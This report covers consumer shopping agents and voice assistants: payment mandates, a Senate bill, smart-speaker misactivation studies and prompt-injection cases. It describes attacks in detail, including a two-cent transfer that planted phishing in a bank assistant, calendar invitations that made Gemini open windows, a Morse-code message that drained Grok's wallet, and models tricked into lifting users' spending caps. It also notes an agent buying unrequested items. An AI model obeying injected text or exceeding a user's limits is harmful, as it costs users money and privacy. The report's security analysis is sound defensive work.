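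Luitel proposes sending the limits with the agent. The provider would turn the request into rules that other companies' systems can check: search for 15 minutes, make no purchase, and pass no buying power to another agent. The user would approve these rules before the agent started, and the provider would then sign them digitally so that others could tell who had issued them and whether anyone had changed them. A random reference number would link the task to every later record. If the agent tried to buy a shirt, the retailer would check the purchase against the rules at checkout and refuse it, and the customer would receive a plain message saying the agent had tried to buy a shirt without permission.

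This scheme is weakest where it translates ordinary language into rules. "Do not buy it" is easy to convert, but "a good hotel" is not. Luitel proposes keeping the original words next to the rules so that an investigator can compare them. This helps to establish who made the mistake, but only after the money has been spent.

### What a signed mandate proves

Google has built part of such a system, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which is a set of technical rules for purchases by agents. According to PPC Land, Google handed AP2 over to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that sets authentication standards, on 28 April 2026. Google released version 0.2 at the same time, adding support for purchases that an agent makes while the user is away.

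The main device in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* is the mandate, a digitally signed statement of what an agent may do. A purchase needs one mandate for the goods and another for the payment. If the user is present, the process goes roughly like this:

1. The agent fills a basket, and the shop signs a description of the contents and price.
2. The user sees this description on a "trusted surface", an approval screen that runs on ordinary code with no language model involved.
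3. The user approves, which produces the two signed mandates. Each contains a hash of the shop's description, a short fingerprint that would no longer match if anyone altered the price or the product.
4. The shop checks the mandate for the goods, and the provider of the card details checks the one for the payment. Both return signed receipts.

A user who will be away signs conditions instead of a finished basket. AP2's documentation gives the example of buying a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100. The signed conditions form an "open" mandate, which names the agent's digital key and should expire as soon as is practical. When the agent finds the shoes, it signs a "closed" mandate for that purchase, and the shop's software checks the closed mandate against each of the user's conditions. The agent cannot present the same open mandate for another basket unless the first attempt was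 rejected, which prevents it from buying a pair in every shop that meets the price.

Together, the mandates and receipts can prove what the user approved, what the shop offered and whether the two matched. In the shirt example there would be no mandate to buy anything, so a shop that required one would reject the agent's order.

AP2's protection depends largely on whether shops require agents to use it. Operator bought the eggs through Instacart's ordinary website, in Fowler's own session, using a card Instacart had on file. A shop could adopt AP2 for agents that identify themselves and still accept the same order from an agent that clicks through the normal checkout as a human would. AP2 would have stopped the egg purchase only if Instacart had recognised the customer as a program, or if OpenAI had barred Operator from ordinary checkouts.

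The specification also does not cover how the agent works out what the user wants, the rules for settling disputes, how long companies must keep their records, or how anyone retrieves them. It says an automatic way for a bank to request the mandate for the goods would be useful, but this version does not include one.

An early version of AP2 went slightly further and included a table of common disputes. For example, an agent might pick blue shoes when the user wanted red. If the user approved the basket, their signature is evidence that they accepted blue. If the agent bought the shoes on its own, the difference between the user's conditions and the basket is evidence of the agent's error. The document described the table as a non-binding guide, since each payment network sets its own liability rules.

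Better evidence may therefore hurt customers as often as it helps them. A person who taps "approve" without noticing the colour has signed a record that the shop can use against them. The early version also set out who should normally be held accountable: the user, the merchant or the card issuer. The agent would be blamed only when one of its important decisions was wrong. An agent has no money, and that passage did not specify whether its maker would pay, an omission that suits Google because it makes agents.

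### What the Senate bill would change

The AI AGENT Act (Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act) would give agents legal duties to their users. According to the U.S. Senate's record, Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, introduced it as S. 5051 on 21 July 2026, and it went to the Commerce Committee. Davis Wright Tremaine calls it one of the first serious federal attempts to regulate consumer agents.

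Large online platforms would have to let customers use outside agents on the same terms as they use the platform themselves. Providers of those agents would register with the FTC. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would identify or develop ways to verify an agent's permissions and to keep records that others can audit.

The duties are clearest in the June discussion draft of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026). It would bar an agent from managing a user's purchases in a way that is "inconsistent with the directions or reasonable expectations of the user". The agent would have to act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person and keep real-time records, which the user could ask to see. A company could not remove these duties through its terms of service.

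Buying the shirt or Fowler's eggs would plainly violate the user's directions. Whether booking the hotel would violate them depends on what a user can reasonably expect from the word "good". But users would not automatically get their money back after a violation. Under the draft, they could complain to the FTC, which could remove the provider from the register and fine it, counting each affected user as a separate violation. Davis Wright Tremaine found no rule in the bill as introduced for dividing losses among customers, sellers, platforms and agent providers when an agent acts without authority. The bill also does not settle when an agent can legally bind its user to a purchase.

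The bill also assumes that agents enter a platform through a separate interface. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that it does not address agents that take over a user's browser and act as the user, which is how Operator bought the eggs. Luitel adds that the bill would require each agent to keep its own records, but does not expressly require a verifiable chain of evidence linking them to the retailer's and payment service's records.

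Technical standards for shoppers' agents may take a while. NIST published a draft paper on agents' identity and permissions in February 2026, but Luitel notes that its proposed first project covers only agents working inside organisations. Later work may cover agents that individuals send to other companies' websites.

### The banks' warning

On 22 September 2026, six banks published their own principles for shopping by agents: NatWest, Bank of America, ING, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and New Zealand's ASB Bank. They said the technology was advancing faster than industry standards and consumer protections, according to a Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune, *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026). Customers were enthusiastic about agents, but worried that the agents would buy the wrong thing, spend too much or lose money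 to fraud, and were unsure who would help them if something went wrong.

Two of the risks the banks named affect refunds. An agent might ask for a customer's card details and type them into a website, which leaves a record that looks much like the customer's own purchase. Or it might steer the customer towards a payment method with weaker refund rights. The banks want companies to disclose when an agent takes part in a transaction, which would at least let card issuers identify the disputes that involve one. They also want more openness about how agents make decisions.

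The banks have their own interests. They handle the complaints, they want customers to keep paying by card, and disclosure might give them grounds to reject a claim as easily as to accept it. None of the proposals Reuters reported would commit a bank to refunding an agent's mistake.

For now, a customer's best protection is to limit what the agent can access. Kiplinger reports Painter's advice to give agents read-only access, which would have prevented the egg purchase, or to open a separate current account with a small balance for them to spend. The small balance caps the loss, but payments from a current account fall under the debit rules, whose protection excludes payments made by anyone the customer has given access. The customer may therefore have less chance of recovering whatever the agent spends.

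## How often did speakers record people by accident?

If a smart speaker mistakes ordinary speech for its wake word, it starts sending audio from the room to its maker's servers, even though nobody has asked it for anything. In 2020, two research groups played recorded speech to smart speakers for days to measure how often this happens.

### Seven speakers and 134 hours of television

Dubois and colleagues played 134 hours of Netflix to a Google Home Mini, an Apple HomePod, a Harman Kardon Invoke running Cortana, and four Echo Dots. The 12 shows, which included *The Office* and *Narcos*, had hundreds of different voices, and the subtitles showed what the characters had said. The team ran everything twice in the United States and twice in Britain, for a total of 536 hours. They left the Invoke out of the British tests because Harman Kardon did not sell it there.

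The researchers looked for misactivations in three ways. They filmed the speakers to catch the light that comes on when one wakes, searched network traffic for bursts that looked like uploaded audio, and read the activation logs that Amazon and Google show to customers. They ignored any activation where the wake word appeared in the subtitles within 20 seconds. On the Amazon and Google speakers, the camera footage and the logs agreed on at least 96% of misactivations, so the light was a reliable sign that audio had left the device. Apple offered no log, and the HomePod's background traffic was too uneven to help, so its count comes from the camera footage.

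The most quoted result, "up to 0.95 misactivations an hour", comes from a single Echo Dot, set to answer to "Echo", during one show, *Riverdale*. It had about ten misactivations in eleven hours. Over all 12 shows, the Invoke had the most misactivations in the American tests, with 54, or 0.40 an hour. The Echo Dot set to "Echo" had 53 and the HomePod 51.

Even 0.40 may be too high as a rate per hour of listening. The researchers pooled the misactivations from both playings, counted repeats once, and divided by the length of a single playing. If every misactivation had occurred in only one of the two playings, the Invoke's rate would be 0.20. However, the camera may have missed some misactivations, which would make the true rate higher.

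Misactivations typically lasted four seconds or less, but a tenth of the HomePod's lasted ten seconds or more, long enough to record a sentence or two of private conversation. The team found no evidence that any speaker recorded constantly.

Some triggers sounded like the wake word. "Pickle" and "head coach" woke a speaker listening for "Echo", and "I'm sorry" woke Siri. Many others sounded nothing like it, and the researchers could not reproduce them by reading the lines aloud. The TV series *Narcos* caused the most misactivations per word, mainly through Spanish dialogue and indistinct English, so people whose speech the device handles badly may be more likely to be recorded by accident.

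When the team replayed the suspect passages ten more times, most misactivations occurred in fewer than a quarter of all the runs. Because they were inconsistent, a family could not have protected itself by learning which words to avoid.

### A thousand triggers and a disagreement

Researchers at Ruhr University Bochum and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy tested 11 speakers from eight manufacturers, including three Chinese models and a German one. They published a collection of more than 1,000 sounds that wrongly woke a speaker (Schönherr, Golla et al., 2020, *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*). The collection is this large mostly because they searched so extensively. They had synthetic voices read out 50,000 English words, which alone produced 826 triggers.

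The tests with ordinary recordings better reflect daily life. Thirteen days' worth of television, news and speech recordings contained 197 triggers for Cortana, 99 for "Alexa", 16 for Google and 8 for the HomePod. Six hours of noise without speech or music contained none.

The German study's 8 HomePod triggers in 312 hours are hard to reconcile with the 51 that Dubois and colleagues found in 134 hours, a rate nearly 15 times higher. The two studies also differ on repeatability. In the German study, around three quarters of the Amazon and Google triggers worked in at least four replays out of ten.

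Differences in method explain part of the gap between the two studies. Schönherr and colleagues counted a trigger only if it worked again in at least one of ten replays, which removed many one-off errors. They also excluded words related to the wake word, such as "Alexander", while Dubois and colleagues excluded only exact matches. Differences in software versions and laboratory acoustics may explain some of the rest. Quoting a single figure for how often "smart speakers" record by accident therefore means choosing between results that differ by more than a factor of ten for the same product.

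### Why detectors make mistakes

The German team gained full access to the software of a first-generation Echo and could see how it detects the wake word. The Echo scores each candidate sound from 0 to 1 by how closely it matches. Above 0.57, the Echo lights up and sends the audio to Amazon. Between 0.1 and 0.57, it logs a near miss and uploads nothing. While the Echo plays music or carries a call, the threshold drops to 0.43, presumably because a voice is harder to pick out over the device's own sound.

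No setting of that threshold removes both kinds of error. If Amazon raises it, the Echo wakes less often by accident but ignores more people who are talking to it, and lowering it does the reverse. Both errors appeared in the television tests. Characters said "computer" 60 times, but only 12 of those woke an Echo Dot listening for the word, though Amazon may have been filtering out some uses on purpose. In April 2020 Google began letting owners adjust their speakers' sensitivity.

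The company's servers check again for the wake word a second or two into the upload. Microsoft's servers rejected all but 8 of Cortana's 197 false triggers. For other wake words, the servers accepted about half of the false triggers, and the upload could then last ten seconds or more.

A low error rate can still produce a lot of mistakes, because people at home mostly talk to each other. Kim, Anjum and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Attention System (SAS)*, give an example with convenient numbers. They work for Attention Labs, a company whose software decides whether someone is addressing a device without relying on a wake word. They assume a home with 100 stretches of speech an hour, of which 8 are for the device. With a camera to help, the software accepts 93% of those 8 and wrongly accepts 2.1% of the other 92:

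`genuine requests accepted = 8 × 0.93 ≈ 7.4 an hour`

`other speech accepted = 92 × 0.021 ≈ 1.9 an hour`

A fifth of what gets through is therefore private talk, even though the software correctly rejects 98% of the private talk it picks up. When a television is on, the false-trigger rate rises to 7.8%. Under the same assumptions, that is 7.2 false triggers an hour, about as many as the genuine requests. The company made these measurements on its own recordings, but the 8% is an assumption.

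Wake-word researchers still accept some false alarms. *Toward Elastic Speech Inference* (2026) sets its detector's threshold to miss as few wake words as possible while allowing up to 0.5 false alarms per hour of continuous speech.

### A year beside the television

At four hours of television a day, the highest rate in the American study comes to

`0.95 × 4 × 365 ≈ 1,390 misactivations a year`

but that household would have to watch nothing except *Riverdale*. The other measurements give quite different totals.

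| Speaker and material | Misactivations an hour | A year at four hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| Echo Dot set to "Echo", *Riverdale* only (Dubois and colleagues) | 0.95 | about 1,390 |
| Invoke, all 12 shows (Dubois and colleagues) | 0.40 | about 580 |
| Echo Dot set to "Alexa", all recordings (Schönherr and colleagues) | 0.32 | about 460 |
| HomePod, all recordings (Schönherr and colleagues) | 0.03 | about 40 |

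Nearly all of these events would end with a few seconds of audio on a server. That is a privacy harm, and it later led to lawsuits, but the speaker would not have bought anything or sent anyone a message unless the talk after the false wake word also sounded like a command.

### Four mishearings in Portland

In May 2018 a woman in Portland, Oregon, told the Seattle television station KIRO 7 that one of her husband's employees, who was in Seattle, had received a recording of the couple talking at home about hardwood floors. He had phoned to tell them to unplug their Alexa devices. The family had Amazon devices in every room to control the heating, lights and security system.

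Amazon checked its logs and gave this account:

1. A word in the conversation sounded like "Alexa", and an Echo woke up.
2. Alexa took the next words as a request to send a message, and asked aloud, "To whom?"
3. It matched more of the conversation to a name in the customer's contact list, and asked whether that name was right.
4. It heard the answer "right" in the talk that followed, and sent the recording.

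The woman, whom the station named only as Danielle, said the device had not spoken before sending the message. Both accounts could be true if the Echo asked its questions quietly or in another room, but then the questions would not have protected anyone.

Such a chain can be rare for one family but common across all of a company's speakers. To illustrate with invented odds, suppose that after a misactivation, each of the three later mishearings happens once in 100 tries, independently of the others. One misactivation in a million would then lead to a stray message. A speaker that activates by accident 580 times a year would send one about every 1,700 years, but ten million such speakers would send 5,800 a year. Amazon called the Portland case "an extremely rare occurrence", so the true rate is probably lower, although muffled messages to friends could go largely unreported.

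The estimate depends heavily on the number of steps. If Alexa had sent the message without asking whether it had the right name, the same odds would give 580,000 accidental messages a year.

An agent may need fewer steps than that, because it can take the recipient and the message from a single sentence. It also isn't limited to a fixed list of intents, so it can find a plausible request in much more of the talk it overhears.

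### Can a language model tell when nobody asked?

The same ability might help an agent notice that people are talking to each other. In *Not All Speech Is Intent*, Samsung researchers Saraswat, Neelagiri and Yadav (2026) tested this on 3,667 interactions from a commercial voice assistant, 1,309 of them accidental. They gave a language model the transcript, along with information about the sound and the device, and asked whether the person had meant to wake the assistant. The system blocked a request only if the model was confident enough that the activation was an accident.

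When the system needed 85% confidence to block a request, it blocked 6% of genuine requests made in clean audio and 21% of those with noise or unclear pronunciation, and it let through 45% of accidental ones. When it needed 95% confidence, it blocked no genuine requests made in clean audio but let through 97% of accidental ones.

The researchers then added a memory of past errors, which the system inferred from reactions such as "stop" or a repeated request. At a 90% bar, this cut the share of accidental requests that got through from 75% to 59%. It also slightly reduced the share of clean genuine requests that the system blocked.

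Sound-alike errors happen when a device mistakes similar-sounding words for its wake word, so a typed request cannot cause one. But any device that starts listening on its own involves a trade-off between acting too readily and not readily enough.

In Follow Up Mode, Alexa+ now listens for a few more seconds after every answer, according to Notebookcheck, and has to work out whether "yes, tomorrow" is meant for Alexa or for someone across the table. A misactivation that produces an answer could also start a second period of listening. eMarketer's *Alexa+ rolls out by default and tests user trust*, citing PCMag, reports that some Prime members whom Amazon had moved to Alexa+ complained of unsolicited responses and a sense of being monitored. The complaints don't show how often this happens or whether follow-up listening is the cause. Using the previous request as context can help. In earlier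 research cited by Kim and colleagues, a system that did this made 20 to 40% fewer false alarms on follow-ups.

### Glasses and watches that record

The clearest recent case of accidental recording involves Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses, which normally respond to the wake phrase "Hey Meta". *Big surprise* (Keverenge, 2026) reported in October that a few owners had found ordinary conversations in their Meta AI history. *Meta's smart glasses were recording conversations without the wake phrase, company admits* (TechSpot, 2026) adds that one owner saw the problem on three pairs, from two generations, after a software update. That owner had turned off the setting that lets the glasses respond without the wake phrase.

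Meta said it had resolved the issue but did not explain it. The timing suggests that a fault in the update was a more likely cause than the occasional sound-alike word. If so, the old studies would not have predicted it, because they measured speakers that were working normally.

Apple's new watch features pose a different problem, because the owner turns recording on deliberately and the software then has to select which conversations to include. Siri Recap, which was in public testing in early December 2026 and is off by default, listens through the day and summarises what it hears. Apple says the feature uses signals such as the length and clarity of speech to favour conversations the wearer is part of.

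For *With the New Apple Watch, Everyone Will Record What Everyone Says*, Cox (2026) wore the watch over a long weekend with its conversation-summary feature set to run all day. The watch summarised a barista's chats with other customers, part of a phone call in another room and Cox's partner's therapy session. One tester's weekend is too little to establish an error rate, but the therapy session is about as sensitive as anything in the earlier smart speaker cases. The watch also kept a written summary of the session, which is easier to read and search than a ten-second audio clip.

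People use recording apps such as Granola in meetings and, Cox reports, in bars and on dates. The user usually intends to record everyone present, but the others may not know they are being recorded. A better detector would not help them, because the user wants the app to record.

### Assistants that speak up unprompted

Some developers now want assistants to offer help before anyone asks. In one 2026 research competition, a wearable assistant watches through a camera while its user does a task, and about every eight seconds it must decide whether to interrupt with advice or stay silent. *Ambient @ EgoProactive 2026*, an entry in that competition, separates this decision from the wording of the advice, so developers can adjust the threshold for interrupting, much like the Echo's threshold of 0.57.

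An assistant that decides every eight seconds whether to interrupt makes 450 decisions an hour. If it wrongly interrupted at 1% of them, it would do so four or five times an hour, roughly ten times as often as the Invoke woke by accident. A single accuracy score would not show whether an assistant interrupts too much or too little. *From Seeing to Acting* (2026), a survey of smart-glasses research, calls for measuring missed, premature, late and unnecessary interventions separately.

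How much a needless intervention matters depends on what the assistant is allowed to do. *VisionClaw* (2026) describes an always-on agent in smart glasses. People who tried it wanted more chances to review its work and step in, even though it did not yet start tasks by itself. But showing them everything on a screen would have defeated the purpose of a hands-free device.

A badly timed grocery order costs the user money, which is worse than a brief distraction from a badly timed cooking tip. A sensible developer would therefore require much more certainty before the agent places an order than before it offers a tip, and accept that it will sometimes fail to reorder milk when it should.

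## Can an assistant tell its user's commands from other people's words?

On 12 April 2017, Burger King released a 15-second television commercial that ended with an employee asking, "OK Google, what is the Whopper burger?" Google Home speakers within earshot of a television answered by reading out the first line of the burger's Wikipedia entry. Price (2017) reported in *Watching Burger King’s Newest Ad Puts Your Privacy in Jeopardy* that Burger King had recently replaced the entry's text with advertising copy.

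Other people could edit the Wikipedia entry too. Pranksters added that the burger contained "toenails", "cyanide" and a "medium-sized child", according to IBTimes UK's *Google blocks Burger King's new ad from hijacking voice-activated Google Home devices*. Wikipedia eventually restored a plain description and locked the page. Silicon Republic's *OK Google, did Burger King just give you a flame-grilled burn?* (2017) reported that the commercial worked for only "a handful of hours" before Google stopped its speakers from responding. Fortune called the scheme outrageous but not illegal in its headline.

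The San Diego broadcast had set off Echos by accident three months earlier, but Burger King set off Google's speakers on purpose and reached a much larger audience. The commercial worked because the speakers responded to a phrase without checking who said it. Toenails came up in the answer because of a separate weakness: Google took the answer from a text that anyone could edit. An owner who asked about the Whopper that afternoon could have heard the same nonsense without the commercial.

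Not much could go wrong, because the question only triggered a fact lookup and the speaker did nothing with the Wikipedia entry except read it aloud. If a prankster had added an order to the entry to unlock the front door, the speaker would have read the order aloud without carrying it out.

### Ultrasound, lasers and a speaker that commands itself

Security researchers looked for ways to command a smart speaker without its owner noticing. Lentzsch and colleagues reviewed these attacks, which include sounds that people hear as noise but devices recognise as speech, and commands hidden in songs. One team could make Mozilla's DeepSpeech, a speech recognition program, produce a false transcript every time. But most of these tests fed sound files straight into the software, and Lentzsch and colleagues found that the attacks rarely worked when the sound had to travel through the air.

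Ultrasound worked better on real devices. People cannot hear it, but the electronics in many microphones turn part of it into a signal that resembles ordinary speech. In 2017, researchers at Zhejiang University used an ultrasonic loudspeaker to command several voice assistants, including Siri and Alexa, from less than two metres away. A team in Illinois later extended the range to about 7.5 metres with an array of loudspeakers.

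Some microphones also react to light that varies in brightness, so a laser can send them commands from much farther away than ultrasound can. In 2019, researchers in Japan and Michigan reported using a laser and a telephoto lens to command smart speakers from as far as 110 metres away. The laser needed a clear line of sight to the microphone, but it worked through a closed window. Success with both ultrasound and lasers varied a lot with the device and the distance, so no single percentage describes either method.

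A third group showed in 2022 that some Echo speakers would carry out commands played through their own loudspeakers. The attack needed no special equipment near the victim, but the attacker first had to get the Echo to play the audio, for example through a Bluetooth connection or a radio skill. Most of the commands the group tried worked.

No burglary, theft or unwanted order seems to have been publicly traced to any of these methods. Some attacks may have gone unrecognized, because a victim who found an unexplained command in the device's history would probably assume it had activated by mistake. Still, such attacks are probably rare, since an attacker has to prepare for one home at a time and gains access only to the functions the owner has set up. A burglar who can see a speaker through a window also has easier ways to get in. Residents and visitors, who can simply speak to the device,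 have caused far more trouble than laser attacks have.

### A two-cent bank transfer

Agents have a similar problem with text. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe a test of the assistant in the app of Bunq, a Dutch bank with more than 20 million customers. Anyone who sends a customer money can fill in the payment's description field. The testers sent €0.02 and wrote instructions to the assistant in that field. When the customer asked an ordinary question about recent transactions, the assistant passed the transaction records to a language model and could then show the customer a convincing phishing message inside the bank's app. Vissers and Van hamme's security firm, Blue41, found the flaw and helped the bank secure the assistant.

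This is prompt injection. It works because the model receives the developer's instructions, the customer's question and the bank records as one long text. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) explain in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* that many applications cannot reliably keep instructions separate from data. A developer can label the records as untrusted, but the label is text too. The model has to infer from a sentence's wording and position whether to obey it, and an attacker can write sentences that look as if they come from the customer or the bank.

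Prompt injection exploits the same broad weakness as Burger King's commercial, but it is worse because it can turn the material an assistant fetches into commands. The older assistants mistook one speaker for another but rarely mistook fetched material for a command. The closest precedent is the Echo that carried out instructions in the audio it was playing through its own loudspeaker.

Agents also take in far more outside material than a smart speaker does. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, points out that every web page, embedded document and advertisement a browser agent loads could carry instructions. Unlike a television commercial, which costs money and is audible to everyone in the room, a sentence on a web page can be added for free, hidden from human readers, and read by every agent that opens the page. Google could deal with the commercial by blocking one recording,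 but an instruction is much harder to block because an attacker can reword it endlessly.

Agents have one advantage over voice assistants, which is that a language model can recognize that instructions don't normally appear in the text of a bank transfer, while a wake-word detector can't judge whether a request makes sense. Most of the recent progress comes from training models to recognize such out-of-place instructions more often.

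### A calendar invitation that opened the windows

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) give the best-known demonstration on a home assistant. They tested Google's Gemini in its web app, its mobile app and Google Assistant, using only their own accounts and devices. The attacker in their scenarios has only the victim's email address, with no special access or expertise in machine learning.

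In most of the demonstrations, the attacker sent the victim a calendar invitation with instructions in the title. When the victim asked Gemini about upcoming events, it read the titles, including the planted one. When the victim then said something as ordinary as "thanks", Gemini carried out the instructions. It switched on a boiler, turned on the lights or opened the windows of the apartment. In other demonstrations it deleted an appointment, opened a Zoom call that streamed video of the user, or sent the subject lines of emails to an outside website.

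The delay until the victim's next message let the attack get around a restriction in Gemini. Gemini was built from several smaller agents, such as one for the calendar and one for the home, and Google had designed it so that only a central model, not the calendar agent, could start the home agent. But the calendar agent passed its output, including the planted title, to the central model, so the instructions were already there when the next message arrived. The central model was allowed to open the windows, and it had no way to detect that the user had never asked for this.

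The researchers described 14 such scenarios and rated the risk of ten of them as high or worse. The ratings are their own, and the likelihood score measures how easy an attack is to carry out, not how often anyone has tried it. The videos prove the attacks were possible but don't show how often an invitation sent to a stranger would work. Some would certainly fail, because users can set their calendars to show only invitations from known senders. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) adds that the instructions take effect only if the user asks about the calendar and Gemini retrieves that particular event, which isn't guaranteed.

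Nassi and colleagues reported their findings to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to fix the problems. In June, Google told them it had added more confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses and software that looks for injected instructions. It also called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed them in use. The researchers estimated that a full set of defences would cut the risks to between very low and medium, but they only recalculated their scores and did not run new attacks.

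Google has since become more cautious about promising a fix. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes for its security team that prompt injection isn't the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on." He describes a routine closer to that used against viruses or spam, in which staff collect new attacks, generate variants and retrain the defences on them.

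### What people have planted on the web

Two large searches for injections outside the laboratory were published in April 2026. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of injections, then checked the matches by hand to exclude articles that only discuss them. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or roughly one page in 124,000. They found more through two other search services, for a total of about 15,300.

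Few of these injections were attempts to steal from anyone. Site operators had planted about four in five of those in the web archive on their own sites, often in technical headers that visitors never see. Across the full collection, 54 stock wordings accounted for 95% of the injections. The most common was an instruction to return random numbers, probably meant to frustrate companies that copy websites automatically. About 4,000 injections aimed to protect a site's content, and another 1,500 or so tried to manipulate reputations. One site had instructions on hundreds of its pages for models to treat it as the authoritative source on its topic and trust no other. Burger King had edited Wikipedia for a similar purpose.

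The researchers then tested the injections in 5,200 trials, in which 13 models had to summarise pages that contained them. The highest compliance rate was 8%, among smaller models given the page as plain text. When the models received the page with its structure intact, so they could see which sentences came from a hidden comment, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. These rates are low, but the injections used crude, recycled wordings, and the trials measured bad summaries rather than purchases.

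Google ran a similar search, using software to find suspicious phrases, Gemini to sort them and people to check the results. It found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, and traps that lead an agent to a page that never finishes loading. It also found a few attempts to steal data and several to delete the files on a user's computer, though most of these looked like experiments by individual website authors. Google concluded that attackers had not yet used the more advanced published methods at scale. But the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Because the starting number was small, this growth suggests interest from attackers more than it suggests danger.

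Both searches covered the public web but missed places such as emails, calendars and private messages, where an attack on a particular person is more likely to appear. They also relied on known phrases, so they could have missed a carefully worded attack. The counts are therefore better evidence about pranksters than about skilled criminals.

By July some of the traps had an obvious financial purpose. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments. The finding shows that somebody wants the money, but it doesn't show that any agent has paid.

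### A wallet emptied by Morse code

In May 2026 an agent wrongly paid out funds from a cryptocurrency wallet attached to the account of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. A payment program called Bankrbot creates such a wallet for every X account that deals with it, and makes the transfers that the account requests in public posts.

CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reconstructed the theft from posts on X. The attacker reportedly sent Grok a message in Morse code, which Grok translated in a public reply as a request for Bankrbot to send tokens to the attacker. Bankrbot processed the reply as a valid request from Grok's account and sent 3 billion DRB tokens, worth between $155,000 and $200,000. The attacker had deleted the original message by the time CryptoSlate looked for it, so the Morse code detail comes from other people's reports, but the transfer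 is recorded on a public ledger.

Bankrbot checked who was speaking, and the check succeeded because the request came from the account that controlled the wallet. But a stranger had chosen the words. A smart speaker that recognised its owner's voice would have the same weakness if the owner read a stranger's note aloud. Bankr's developer said that an earlier version of Bankrbot had ignored all replies from Grok for this reason, and that the team had lost the block when it rewrote the software.

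The developer said the attacker had returned 80% of the money. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that, according to a group representing the token's holders, the attacker offered to return it only after the group's members had obtained the attacker's personal details. If the remaining 20% was never returned, the final loss was between $31,000 and $40,000. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents. Its AI-written summary, *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), classes the theft as an incident with actual harm.

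This is the clearest confirmed loss so far, but it isn't very representative, because few people let a program spend six-figure sums in response to a public post. Most of the other alarming reports from 2026 are demonstrations. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes how four research teams broke agents in four different ways within ten days in July. One attack targeted Claude's browser extension, and another planted false memories. In November, researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale got nine of ten leading models to lift spending caps that users had set, according to *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (PYMNTS, 2026). That result matters most for shopping agents, because a spending cap doesn't protect users if the model can change it.

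### How well current models resist

Published rates of resistance to prompt injection range from nearly perfect to very poor, partly because models differ and partly because the tests do. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648, or about 3%, succeeded. Every model failed sometimes, with rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some methods worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several companies, so an attacker doesn't have to devise a new method for each product.

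Newer models have done better on some tests. The Decoder reported Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. When the model acted as a browser agent, attacks failed in all 129 test scenarios. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% against the previous model.

The same model did worse on a test that a different company designed. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* gives agents long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and plants attacks based on ones its staff have seen. Its November results include:

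| Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 33.3% |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% |

PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it has a reason to build a hard test, just as Anthropic has a reason to publish the tests its models do well on. The margins of error are also wide, at about four percentage points for Opus 5, but even the bottom of that range is well above zero. A customer who read only that Opus 5 had stopped every attack in a browser would overestimate how safe it is with office files. The improvement from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 and from Grok 4.5 to 4.7 is harder to dismiss, because PromptArmor gave all four models the same test.

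Attackers can also try again. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's figures for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, when it operated a computer through the screen. Without extra safeguards, one attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. With safeguards, 200 attempts still succeeded 57.1% of the time. If every attempt had been an independent 17.8% chance, the chance of at least one success would have been

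`1 − (1 − 0.178)^200 ≈ 100%`

The lower real figure means some attacks kept failing however often the testers repeated them. A model's weaknesses are therefore uneven, and an attacker gains more by finding a weak spot than by repeating the same attack. In a coding environment with tight limits, all 200 attempts against the same model failed.

OpenAI's recent figures suggest that models still have more trouble resisting instructions in outside material than direct attacks. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that the company measured 99.99% resistance to direct attempts to override the model's instructions, and 97.13% when the instructions were in content the model had fetched. The failure rates were therefore 1 in 10,000 for direct attempts and 287 in 10,000 for fetched content.

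A rate of 97% would be fine for a spelling checker. In security, the software developer Simon Willison argues, a filter that catches 99% of attacks is "effectively worthless", because attackers will look for the remaining 1% and need to succeed only once. His argument seems right for an agent with access to someone's email or bank account, where one successful attack may be enough. It is too harsh for a prankster's web page, where nobody is adapting the attack and most failures do little harm.

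### Will it stay a demonstration?

A sceptic could point out that ultrasound attacks also alarmed researchers and worked on real products, but did no real harm. Most prompt injections on the web are jokes or attempts to deter copying. Models resist them better each year, and thieves can still send people ordinary phishing emails instead. Apart from the case of one unusual cryptocurrency wallet, there are few public reports of money lost this way.

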